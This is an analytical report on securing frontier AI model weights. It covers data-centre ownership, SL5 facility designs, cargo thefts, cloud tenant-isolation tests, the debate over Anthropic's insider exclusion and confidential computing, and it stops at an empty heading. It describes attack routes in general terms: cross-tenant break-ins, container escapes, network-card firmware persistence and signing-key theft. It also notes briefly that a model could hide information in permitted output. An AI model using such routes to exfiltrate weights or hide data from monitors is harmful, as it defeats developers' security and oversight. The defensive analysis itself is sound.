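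Power and cooling problems threaten availability more than secrecy. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists control systems that outsiders can manipulate among the reasons foreign adversaries target US data centres. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that predicts China will delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. That prediction is speculative, but most of these parts come from China, according to the report, and a developer with its own site would have to keep spares.

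Cloud providers also use builders, chip suppliers and cooling contractors. A developer that owns its site no longer depends on the provider, and it has the right to choose these other companies, escort their staff and refuse them entry. How much the developer benefits depends on whether it uses these rights.

### The equipment thefts of 2026

Thieves have been stealing data centre equipment before it reaches the building. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC investigation that put the losses at more than $100 million since June 2026. In one case, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a campus in Fayetteville, Georgia. The trailer turned up in a lot a few days later without its $13 million of equipment. A $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared in a similar way after someone manipulated its GPS tracker.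 In November, *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* (Brink, 2026) reported that police in Oakland had opened a grand theft investigation into another load.

Overhaul, a company that sells supply chain security, has tracked more than $150 million in stolen AI cargo since it began counting. It found that such thefts had risen 34% since 2024 and that the value of the stolen goods had more than doubled (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the total in the hundreds of millions and reports that thieves funnel hardware to China. The two totals cover different periods and probably overlap.

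None of these accounts mentions a stolen machine that held model weights, and nobody appears to have reported one elsewhere. Most of the equipment was stolen on its way to data centres or construction sites, before a developer could have loaded a model onto it, and chip memory loses its contents without power. The thieves wanted goods to resell and did not always know what they were taking. In September, thieves took two trailers from PlusAI, a self-driving truck company in California. One had Nvidia's name on it, but both contained only sand, which PlusAI uses as a test load.

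These thefts are therefore poor evidence about how well anyone guards a finished data centre, but better evidence about the risk of tampering, because they show that organised groups can defeat an escort and a tracker. Someone who can keep a trailer for several days could also alter the servers inside and leave them for the police to find. A developer should treat recovered equipment as untrustworthy, and probably also any delivery with an unexplained gap in its journey.

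Road security would matter even more under the SL5 draft, which has developers carry large transfers of weights between sites on encrypted drives instead of sending them over a network. A thief who hijacked the vehicle carrying the drives would have a full encrypted copy of the weights and would need only the key to read it.

### RAND's design for an inference data centre

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. A year later, Thiergart listed as an open research question whether a developer could continue inference at all at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says it can, in a purpose-built site that is much less flexible than an ordinary data centre. The site would run models that are already trained.

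The design starts by dividing the system into strictly separated partitions. Machines in one partition can then hold the weights while machines in another receive users' questions, so an intruder who takes over the machines that receive questions still has to cross a guarded boundary to reach the weights.

One-way links called data diodes carry information across these boundaries. A typical diode is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software fault can make data flow backwards. Answering a question therefore requires two links, one to carry the question in and another to carry the answer out. Ordinary internet software doesn't work over a single diode, because the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived. An attacker could still use the outgoing link to steal the weights a little at a time, so that link needs further protection.

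That protection comes from the protocols, the rules that govern messages between partitions. RAND wants engineers to verify these protocols formally, which means proving mathematically that each one follows its specification for every possible message. Ordinary testing covers only the messages someone thought to try. A proof could establish, for example, that nothing leaves except text of a permitted length and format, but a model might still hide information in that text. A proof also would not reveal errors in the specification itself.

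The software stays fixed after installation, so an intruder has fewer flaws to find and no regular updates to hijack. RAND would also simplify the hardware, down to the circuits, so that each component has only the features its job requires. Formal verification depends on keeping the system simple and the software fixed, because engineers would have to redo their proofs each time a program changed. Only a few people are allowed into the building.

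Comer, who works at RAND, and Young reached similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started from the losses a data centre's owner could not accept, rather than from a list of attacks. They listed the steps a generic data centre carries out, cut every step and feature they could, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process. The resulting design has fixed software with no networking, custom equipment, restricted deliveries, very few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, a developer that buys an ordinary data centre and adds guards will not get close to SL5, even though it owns the facility.

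RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the design's operational drawbacks. Each change would be slow and expensive for a developer that improves its model every few weeks, and a model with so few connections could hardly search the web for its users. RAND acknowledges that these constraints limit general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. It says such a site can be built today with proven technologies, but it also urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody had built one by August 2026.

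### Facilities for training at SL5

The SL5 Task Force is working mainly on protecting models while a developer trains them and uses them for its own research. In its draft, the task force envisions a developer whose models carry out much of its AI research. The most valuable use of a model may therefore be internal, and a site used only for training and internal research needs no public access.

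The draft puts the whole site on a network with no outside connections. This network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines with direct access to the weights. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers cannot write and run code there interactively. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights, including those the models design themselves, run elsewhere on the isolated network. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. The racks stand in shielded enclosures that reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

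Each enclave has to fit in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. This conflicts with how some companies now train models. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model across them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may prove infeasible under their rule, and speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical drives. They list this problem among their open questions, along with whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

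The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips and vetted staff. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* supports this order, arguing that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and that some cannot be added later at all. An ordinary security certificate would not be enough, because the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training.

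The draft's building requirements don't depend on who owns the building, so a provider could build a facility to this standard and rent it to a developer. Data centre operators took part in the work, and the draft's acknowledgements include the head of security at Fluidstack, Anthropic's data centre partner.

The draft lets the organisation's own chief security officer or site security manager approve the facility, whereas a government official approves the secret rooms that the facility is modelled on. This provision deserves more scrutiny if the developer owns the site, because the developer could approve the site under pressure to start a training run on time. If the developer rented, a second company would at least have its own view of whether the site was ready.

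### Money, time and people

Few companies can afford to own all the machines they need. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* cites projections that the hyperscalers' capital spending alone could pass a trillion dollars by 2027. Anthropic's spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 was about 0.15% of the value of its leases that had not yet begun. A small site for a few copies of the weights would cost far less than the whole fleet, so expense is a weaker argument against owning such a site.

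Building a facility also takes longer than developing a new model. OpenAI's leased campus in Ohio will have no capacity before 2028, even though it does not have to meet SL5. A developer that started an SL5 site now would be building it for models several generations away, and would have to guess their size, their power needs and which chips will run them.

Developers may find it harder to recruit trustworthy staff than to raise money. If two people with the highest clearance must be in the protected area at all times, each site needs 336 hours of cover a week. That takes nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or for escorting technicians who replace broken parts. Thiergart considers US government clearance too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many technical specialists who are not US citizens. Most frontier engineers would also refuse to move to the desert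 to work beside a data centre, so the SL5 draft allows for remote offices in cities such as San Francisco. Each office must meet the same rules as the data centre.

Customer demand makes it harder to keep weights in a few highly secure sites. According to Brookings, inference appears to account for a growing share of spending on computing, and each new inference site adds another full copy of the weights. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many data centres outside the West, where it thinks they will be especially vulnerable. A developer could perhaps staff one or two SL5 sites by the end of the decade, but not plausibly twenty, so the copies that serve the public would remain in less secure places, whether or not the developer owned them.

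### What owners and renters have published

Outsiders have little evidence about whether developers that own their data centres protect weights better than those that rent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The twelve include Microsoft, which owns data centres, and Anthropic, which rents. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

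Protection against weight theft falls under the risk treatment part of the assessment, where the median score was 21%. A company that matched the best commitment found anywhere in that part would have scored 54%. Risk treatment also covers safeguards against misuse and risk monitoring, so these figures don't measure weight security alone. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they caution that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. Anthropic's lead is therefore in written commitments, and many commitments across the industry use phrases such as "may consider".

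Developers that rent cloud servers also have more reason to publish about security, since they have to explain how weights can be safe on another company's machines. In a paper on confidential inference, for example, Anthropic sets the goal that a model's owner should not have to trust the company hosting it. A developer that runs its own data centres has no outside host and so has less reason to write such a paper. The lack of one does not show how good its security is.

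The list of people thanked in the SL5 draft raises the same difficulty. It includes current security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but only former employees of Google and nobody from Meta. This doesn't show that the developers that rent take the problem more seriously, because the list was unfinished and included only people who wished to be named. Google and Meta may have had staff in the working groups who preferred not to be named.

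## Renting from a cloud provider

A developer with one or two very secure sites of its own would probably still serve most of its users from rented machines, where the weights face two threats. An outsider or another customer may get through the provider's defences. The provider's own staff or managers may also take the weights, and defences against outsiders do little to stop people who already work behind them.

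### Tests at 25 providers in 2026

Customers usually cannot test a provider's infrastructure, so there is little public evidence of how well providers keep customers apart. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies renting out AI chips, has unusual access because providers lend it machines to review. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the firm tested 32 clusters (groups of linked AI servers) from 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers started with an ordinary customer's access and looked for ways to see or reach other customers. They used only publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years.

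On several clusters, the testers could see metadata about other customers, such as the names of their machines and projects. On one provider's internal network, they listed 532 machine names, some belonging to other customers, and stopped the test there. On another network, they could see 80 servers, although their own four servers could not communicate properly with one another. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its usual setup. Elsewhere, the access token behind a monitoring dashboard gave access to the logs of every customer, including banks, phone companies and a national intelligence agency.

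A thief who obtains metadata showing which machines belong to an AI developer, and how busy they are, knows which ones to target but does not yet have a copy of the weights.

The most serious finding was that one customer of a cloud provider could break into another customer's account. The provider ran several customers' work on the same servers, against the advice of the company whose software it used to separate the customers. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. The testers found three possible ways to obtain another customer's credentials and run commands on its machines, and they built one of them in an afternoon. To demonstrate it without harming anyone, they broke from one account into a second that they also controlled. If the second account had been running a developer's model, they could very probably have read the weights. The provider fixed the problem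 after months of reminders.

One crossing among 25 providers is a rate of 4%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. The testers also did not attack strangers' accounts, so they may have missed other crossings.

### How one mistake exposes a customer

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, such as a missed patch or a wrong setting, immediately exposes one customer to another. The table lists the main kinds they describe. The last column is an inference from what changes when a developer rents whole bare-metal servers.

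| Design fault | What another customer might reach | Does renting whole servers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Containers or virtual machines are the only barrier on a shared server | Everything on that server | Yes, since nobody else uses the server |
| Customers share the software that schedules their work | Other customers' credentials and jobs | Yes, if the developer runs its own |
| The shared network has no working barriers | Names of machines, and possibly their traffic | Only if the network is separate too |
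| All customers' storage is on one open network | Files, which could include checkpoints | Only if the storage is separate too |
| Customers can reach the servers' management controllers | The power to restart or reinstall servers | No |
| The provider passes on used servers without a fresh installation | Whatever the last customer left behind | Only if the servers are new or completely wiped |
| One access token covers everyone's monitoring data | Logs and usage figures | Only if the developer does its own monitoring |

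A container is a package of software that shares an operating system with other containers, so it is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine. At several providers, the testers escaped from a container through a flaw in Nvidia's software that had been publicly known since 2025, and took full control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, which still separated them from other customers, but a provider that relied on containers alone would not have had this second barrier.

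Renting whole servers can also expose a developer to other customers. Many AI servers have a network card with a small computer inside, which providers use to enforce the barriers between customers. Nvidia's default setting treats the server's administrator as trusted. When a customer rents the whole server, that administrator is the customer, whom the barriers are supposed to contain. Nanos and colleagues found at least one server where a customer could reach the card in this way. Changes to the card's software survive when the provider wipes the server's disks, so one customer could leave altered software on the card for the next. A developer that rents an entire new site avoids this risk because no other customer uses the servers or has used them before.

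Nanos and colleagues mostly leave the providers unnamed, so readers cannot tell which companies had the worst faults. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from neoclouds, but the findings do not show that their weights are on a faulty cluster. The tests also provide little evidence about attacks by a capable state, which could use unpublished flaws. At least one network finding seems to predate the 2026 round. Nanos and colleagues write that in April 2026 a provider's marketing team twice asked them to remove or soften a sentence about visible machines, and that sentence described a test from November 2025.

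SemiAnalysis rates these providers, sells research about them, and promotes its own auditing tool in the same article, so it benefits when customers worry. When providers were slow to respond, it told their customers and investors about the faults. That gave it unusual power over the providers, but also gave them a strong reason to dispute any false finding. For every fault, SemiAnalysis either received written confirmation of a fix or checked the fix itself.

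### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

The tests focused on neoclouds, so they don't allow an even comparison with the hyperscalers. The clearest difference Nanos and colleagues describe is how the two groups handle security flaws. Only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked security bulletins automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, which gives attackers weeks to exploit a flaw after it becomes public.

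Hyperscalers also do more than neoclouds to encourage outsiders to report flaws. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all publish rules that protect researchers who report problems in good faith. Google and Microsoft also offer rewards that reach six figures, while Nanos and colleagues accuse Amazon and Oracle of being cheap. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for reports. Most of the others offer an email address at best. Without a reward programme, a person who finds a flaw has less reason to report it instead of selling it, though having a programme doesn't prove that a cloud is secure.

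Even a highly rated hyperscaler can run some outdated software. SemiAnalysis gives Microsoft's Azure its Gold rating, and in one comparison Azure passed four checks that an unnamed Bronze provider failed. But in a cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum. The theft of Microsoft's signing key in 2023 was a much worse failure, and customers could not have discovered the danger in advance by running tests from their own accounts.

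For shared machines, the evidence favours the hyperscalers, though the size of their advantage can't be measured. The evidence is less useful for comparing a shared hyperscaler region with a neocloud site built for one developer. The dedicated site has no other customers through whom an attacker could break in, but its operator may still patch late or have less experience of vetting technicians and guarding buildings.

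### Why frontier developers reportedly rent bare metal

According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier developers rent bare metal, insist on zero-trust policies and generally give a neocloud's operators read-only access. Zero trust means verifying where a request comes from even if it arrives from inside the network. With bare metal, the developer doesn't depend on the provider to patch a hypervisor.

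One of the test clusters shows why a developer would want to limit the operator's access. The provider had a key that gave it administrator access to every server without a password. An employee with that key, or anyone who stole it, could have taken over the whole cluster.

Read-only access prevents the provider's operators from installing software or changing settings. This protects mainly against tampering, because someone can steal the weights just by reading them. The developer therefore also has to restrict what operators can see, for instance to temperatures and error counts, and block their access to memory and disks. The provider's engineers can then no longer fix software faults themselves, so the developer has to employ people who can.

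Even on these terms, the provider keeps control of the building, the cabling and usually the management controllers, so a developer that has excluded every other customer still has to trust the provider.

### Habryka's argument about the providers themselves

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this trust conflicted with a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. His argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) has four premises.

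For models that need the protections Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its policy required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers, and Habryka saw no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic did exclude about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to develop novel attacks. But a company with the servers in its own building wouldn't need a novel attack, and Habryka doubted that an exclusion broad enough to include these three companies would cover only about ten groups.

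His next premise is that those companies hold the weights in their ordinary data centres, which he inferred from the many regions where their customers could use Claude. Anthropic has since confirmed part of this. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists its best models, which required ASL-3 protection, as available through all three companies' clouds. Only a version for US national security work ran in Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds. The list does not show how many sites held copies or how Anthropic protected them.

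Habryka then argued that a senior executive could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access, which would let the team alter the entry logs or divert a new copy of the model to a different machine. He thought it quite unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs in these buildings. Even with them, Anthropic would have struggled to verify what the provider said about where the servers were.

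The last premise is that a competent team with such access could extract the weights from a running server. To support it, Habryka cites Anthropic's own paper on hardware protection against a machine's owner and says that most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centres.

The argument about access applies more strongly to managers than to ordinary employees. Large providers design their systems to stop a lone employee from reading customers' data, and AWS says its staff have no way to log in to its main type of server and read that data. But managers decide who designs these systems and who investigates an alarm. The argument about extraction is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know what protections Anthropic negotiated. Habryka was partly guessing from the content and timing of Anthropic's paper.

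He objected that the policy meant little if Anthropic could promise one thing and do another. He did not call the decision to rent particularly reckless. In a postscript, he added that Microsoft, which had that day announced its deal to host Claude, might be vulnerable to a wider range of attackers than Amazon or Google. He was "really not confident" of this, though the US review of the 2023 intrusion had also found that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked.

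### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and that it had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named. He could not discuss specific partners.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three providers could extract the weights even if its senior executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that a 14 May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", dealt with the concern. The second answer concedes something but is compatible with the first, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere without that standard covering a provider's executives.

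Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the threat was outside the policy's scope. He also found it implausible, because he did not believe these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI was far more capable. At current capabilities, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough against them.

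Habryka estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and a roughly 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the resulting scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. These are one person's guesses, but 6% is not small for something this harmful. If every attempt succeeded, adding a 6% yearly risk to the earlier 20-site example would raise the chance of losing the weights from 9.5% to about 15%. No such attempt appears to have become public since, but this is only weak evidence for the forecast, because Habryka gave a 94% chance of no attempt and a successful theft might stay secret.

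### Are a provider's staff insiders?

The disagreement over scope is about what "insider" means. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access, but it did not define "insider" itself.

Habryka took "insider" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors too. He estimated that the excluded group would then number 50 to 100 people, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone at the providers with access to the machines. Karnofsky cited a page on insider threats by the US agency CISA, which he read as supporting a broader meaning. He considered people with authorised access a natural category because they are hard to defend against wherever they work, and because a company has its own reasons to limit their number. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners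 had authorised access to the weights.

Karnofsky said he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights, and was not sure why the policy referred to access to the systems instead. Habryka replied that most data centre managers can reach the machines but have no authorisation to see the weights. Karnofsky's reading therefore weakened his position, because these managers would not count as sophisticated insiders, so the exclusion would not apply to them and Anthropic would have to protect the weights against them. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, but said he was not confident.

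Readers can check the wording against Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 when the company first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. The table lists the attackers in that report and shows where people at a provider might fit.

| Attacker | Did Anthropic promise protection? | Could this describe people at a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | Yes | Only if they recruit or bribe the provider's staff |
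| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Yes, unless they count as insiders |
| Insiders without access to systems that process weights | Yes | Disputed |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | Disputed |
| Insiders working for a state | No | Disputed |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes | Unlikely |
| State programmes aimed at Anthropic | No | Yes, if a state works through the provider |
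| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and novel attacks | No | Arguable for the largest companies |

The full text of the standard favours Habryka's narrow reading. Anthropic lists "internal employees" among the attackers it must withstand, and defines the two kinds of insider in a footnote to those words. In the note it published with the May 2025 change, Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, and did not mention anyone at a cloud company.

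The same report supports Clinton's point about equal treatment. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment, and it required partners to have equivalent controls. These included multifactor login, code review by several people, role-based access, checks that nobody has altered the software, separation from other systems, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone gets access. Anthropic also listed attacks on cloud providers among the routes a thief might take.

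The required controls included protection against insider threats at the partner. This gives Karnofsky some support, because it treats the partner's employees as insiders of a kind. But such controls mainly stop an employee who acts alone. For example, requiring two people to approve each access to the weights helps against a dishonest technician, but much less against a company that can appoint both approvers.

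The broad reading may also narrow Anthropic's promise to withstand organised criminals, who often bribe someone with access or steal that person's login. If a provider's technician counts as a sophisticated insider, the promise may not cover a gang that pays the technician to copy the weights, even though it covers the same gang breaking in over the internet. A developer could make its promise clearer by naming the provider's staff and managers separately and stating which of them it expects to withstand.

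### What Anthropic has said in 2026

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major compute providers, using a different word for the excluded group, or clearly defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise this. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, adopts none of Habryka's three suggestions. It has no clause on compute providers and omits the earlier requirement to document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard.

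Anthropic commits in the policy to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the controls it required of partners in 2025 presumably still apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop standard operations by leading state agencies. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

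The recommendation for models that can automate AI research makes an exception for companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. These companies would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could presumably stop counting them as potential thieves for this purpose. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because a company inside the regime would have to handle a stolen model safely, but competitors would still have a commercial reason to steal one.

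Anthropic's risk reports, which the new policy requires every three to six months, describe the protections in place. The February report repeated earlier wording that includes corporate espionage among the threats Anthropic defends against and excludes sophisticated insiders. It listed ten notable controls, including limits on outgoing data and approval by a second employee. Several apply to Anthropic's own staff and devices and would not restrict a provider's technician. Another uses the cloud's built-in policy tools to prevent anyone from storing weights outside approved locations. Because the provider runs those tools, they protect well against a careless researcher but poorly against the provider's management.

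Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. According to a security blogger's reading of it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that attackers have more places to target as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is unevenly developed. This agrees with what SemiAnalysis found at the neoclouds in the same months. The acknowledgment is also the closest Anthropic has come to saying publicly that some of its providers are less secure than others, though the report does not appear to name them.

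Anthropic expects theft to become more likely for two other reasons. Better AI models help attackers more than defenders, at least at first. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distil its models through customer accounts. Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and state actors that use novel attacks, and says that no frontier developer can currently withstand them.

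The August report again lists ten controls. Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the rule about a second employee's approval. The increase could mean that Anthropic found more weaknesses, or only that it became more careful about what it tells attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), its public list of safety goals, gives caution about attackers as the reason for redactions, which is fair. But readers may need the missing caveats to judge how well the controls work on rented machines.

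An outside reviewer could see the full version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, can request such a review, but the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. That report covers the period up to 15 July, so it does not cover any provider that began hosting Claude after that date.

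### What a provider would gain or lose

No public document settles whether a provider could take the weights, so a developer also has to consider whether a provider would want to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, as Anthropic told investors, and a copy of Claude's weights would save a rival months of work.

But a provider that stole from a customer would put its whole cloud business at risk. Banks and governments rent from the same company, and few would stay if it had copied a customer's most valuable secret. The provider's executives could go to prison. Many people would also have to keep quiet, from the technicians who copied the weights to the researchers who studied them, even after some of them left for other employers.

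Providers also earn money when the developer succeeds. Amazon keeps part of what its customers pay for Claude, and the hyperscalers' investments in Anthropic lose value if a rival catches up. These ties make theft less attractive, but a company that expected to fall permanently behind might still value a leading model more than its stake in a competitor. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to approve a theft, but he qualified this by noting that AI might become far more capable, and models have improved a great deal since November 2025.

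SpaceX is a newer case that Habryka did not discuss. It rents large numbers of chips to Anthropic and also trains its own models, so it has the same mixed motives as Google, but a much shorter history as a cloud provider. Most neoclouds don't train frontier models and would have less use for a copy of the weights. A neocloud that depends on one or two large customers would also be unlikely to survive being caught copying them. A neocloud therefore looks safer than a rival developer on motive, but the evidence on patching and isolation favours the hyperscalers, two of which are among the developer's strongest competitors.

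Even without stealing anything, a provider can see how many chips a developer uses, when a large training run begins and how fast demand is growing. Contracts can restrict how the provider uses this information, but a developer that rents from a rival cannot hide all of it.

These incentives influence companies and their executives. A technician who accepts a bribe keeps the money while the employer bears most of the damage, and a spy who joined the company to get access to the weights doesn't care about its share price. The developer's protection against such people depends on how carefully the provider vets its staff, how few of them it allows near the machines, and whether anyone checks what they do there.

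## Running a model on machines whose owner is not trusted

Besides choosing its provider carefully, a developer can try to rely less on the provider's honesty. Encrypting the stored weights and withholding the key is not enough, because chips ordinarily calculate on unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that stay encrypted, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), it is not yet usable at the scale and speed that AI models need. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere on the provider's machine.

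Confidential computing reduces the part of a machine where the weights are readable. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, from reading that area's memory. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about the chip and the software running in the protected area, which someone can check remotely.

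### From encrypted file to running model

The developer first encrypts the weights on its own systems and copies the encrypted file to the provider. It also prepares the program that will load and run the model, and records the program's fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the program's contents, and it changes if anyone alters a single byte.

The provider starts the program in a protected area. The hardware calculates the fingerprint of what it actually loaded, puts it in a statement, and signs the statement with a secret key that traces back to the chip maker. The statement also includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the protected area can decrypt.

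Next, the program sends the statement to the developer's key service, a separate system that holds the key to the weights. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If both checks pass, it encrypts the weights' key with the new public key, so that only the program can read it, and sends it back through the provider's network. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes this as the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable, because a machine must pass the checks to get the key.

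The program then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to the AI chips, which need similar protection. The developer has to trust someone at each step.

| Step | Whom or what the developer has to trust |
|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | Its own staff and the encryption method |
| Building the program | The programmers, their tools and any outside code they include |
| Signing the statement | The chip maker's design, firmware and signing keys |
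| Releasing the key | The key service and everyone who can change its rules |
| Running the model | The chips' barriers, and the program itself, which must not leak the weights |

The chip maker is the hardest of these to check. If its signing keys leaked, a false statement would look genuine to every key service that relied on them, much as Microsoft's stolen key opened mailboxes across many organisations. A developer that rents Nvidia chips in a server with an Intel processor at least trusts companies other than the one that owns the building. With Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, the provider also designed the hardware that is supposed to keep it out. This is a practical problem for Anthropic, which relies heavily on Amazon's chips. Outside review can help. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the security firm NCC Group examined Amazon's claim that its server design gives Amazon's operators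 no access.

The provider can also stop the service. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that an operator can still switch off the machine, block its network or refuse to start the program.

### The design in Anthropic's paper

Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, wrote the June 2025 paper with Anthropic. The paper sets out design principles for inference and does not describe a system that Anthropic runs. In the design, the model's owner, the customer who sends in data, and the provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. The design also assumes that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected area.

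The program in the protected area is a general-purpose loader. It receives the encrypted weights, obtains the key, runs the model and returns the answers through one fixed channel. Because the loader contains no secrets, all three parties can read its source code and confirm that it uses the weights only for inference. They also need to know that the running program matches that code, because if the provider alone compiled it, the provider could add a function that sends out the weights. The paper's preferred solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical.

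The developer has to remove the fingerprint of each retired loader version from the approved list promptly. Otherwise, if a version was replaced because of a flaw, an attacker can start it, receive the key in the normal way and exploit the flaw. The location of the key service also matters, because a provider that runs it may be able to bypass its rules.

For the two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, provided that the hardware resists physical attacks, the key to the weights is generated and stored inside the protected area, and auditors have checked the code in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer may want to keep such weights unreadable even to itself from the start of training. They leave the design of confidential training to others, and warn that a badly protected backup can defeat the whole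 arrangement.

### What current chips support

Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data centre chips since the H100. The chip signs its own attestation, and the hardware encrypts the weights as they travel from the processor to the AI chip and between AI chips in the same group. A less secure alternative is to attach an ordinary AI chip to a protected area on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure, because data travels unencrypted between the protected area and the AI chip.

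Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted while they are in the AI chip's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they are. *CloakLM*, citing a separate study of Nvidia's design, describes them as unencrypted, with the chip restricting which software can read the memory, because decrypting the weights on every pass would be too slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe the data in the chip's private memory as unencrypted, so the *CloakLM* account is probably right. If so, someone who could probe the chip itself might recover the weights without breaking any encryption.

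The largest protected group of machines that *CloakLM* mentions is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, and traffic between racks travels without this encryption. One unprotected machine in the group breaks the protection. A single rack can hold a trillion-parameter model for inference, but a large training run uses many racks, so confidential computing currently suits inference much better than training.

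*CloakLM* reports that most inference still runs without confidential computing. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring it into production on Azure, as were Amazon and Anthropic on AWS, but that the gap between demonstrations and production systems was substantial. One obstacle is that engineers lose some of their usual tools. Nvidia disables detailed performance tracing on its chips in this mode because the tracing could leak what is in memory.

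### The cost in speed

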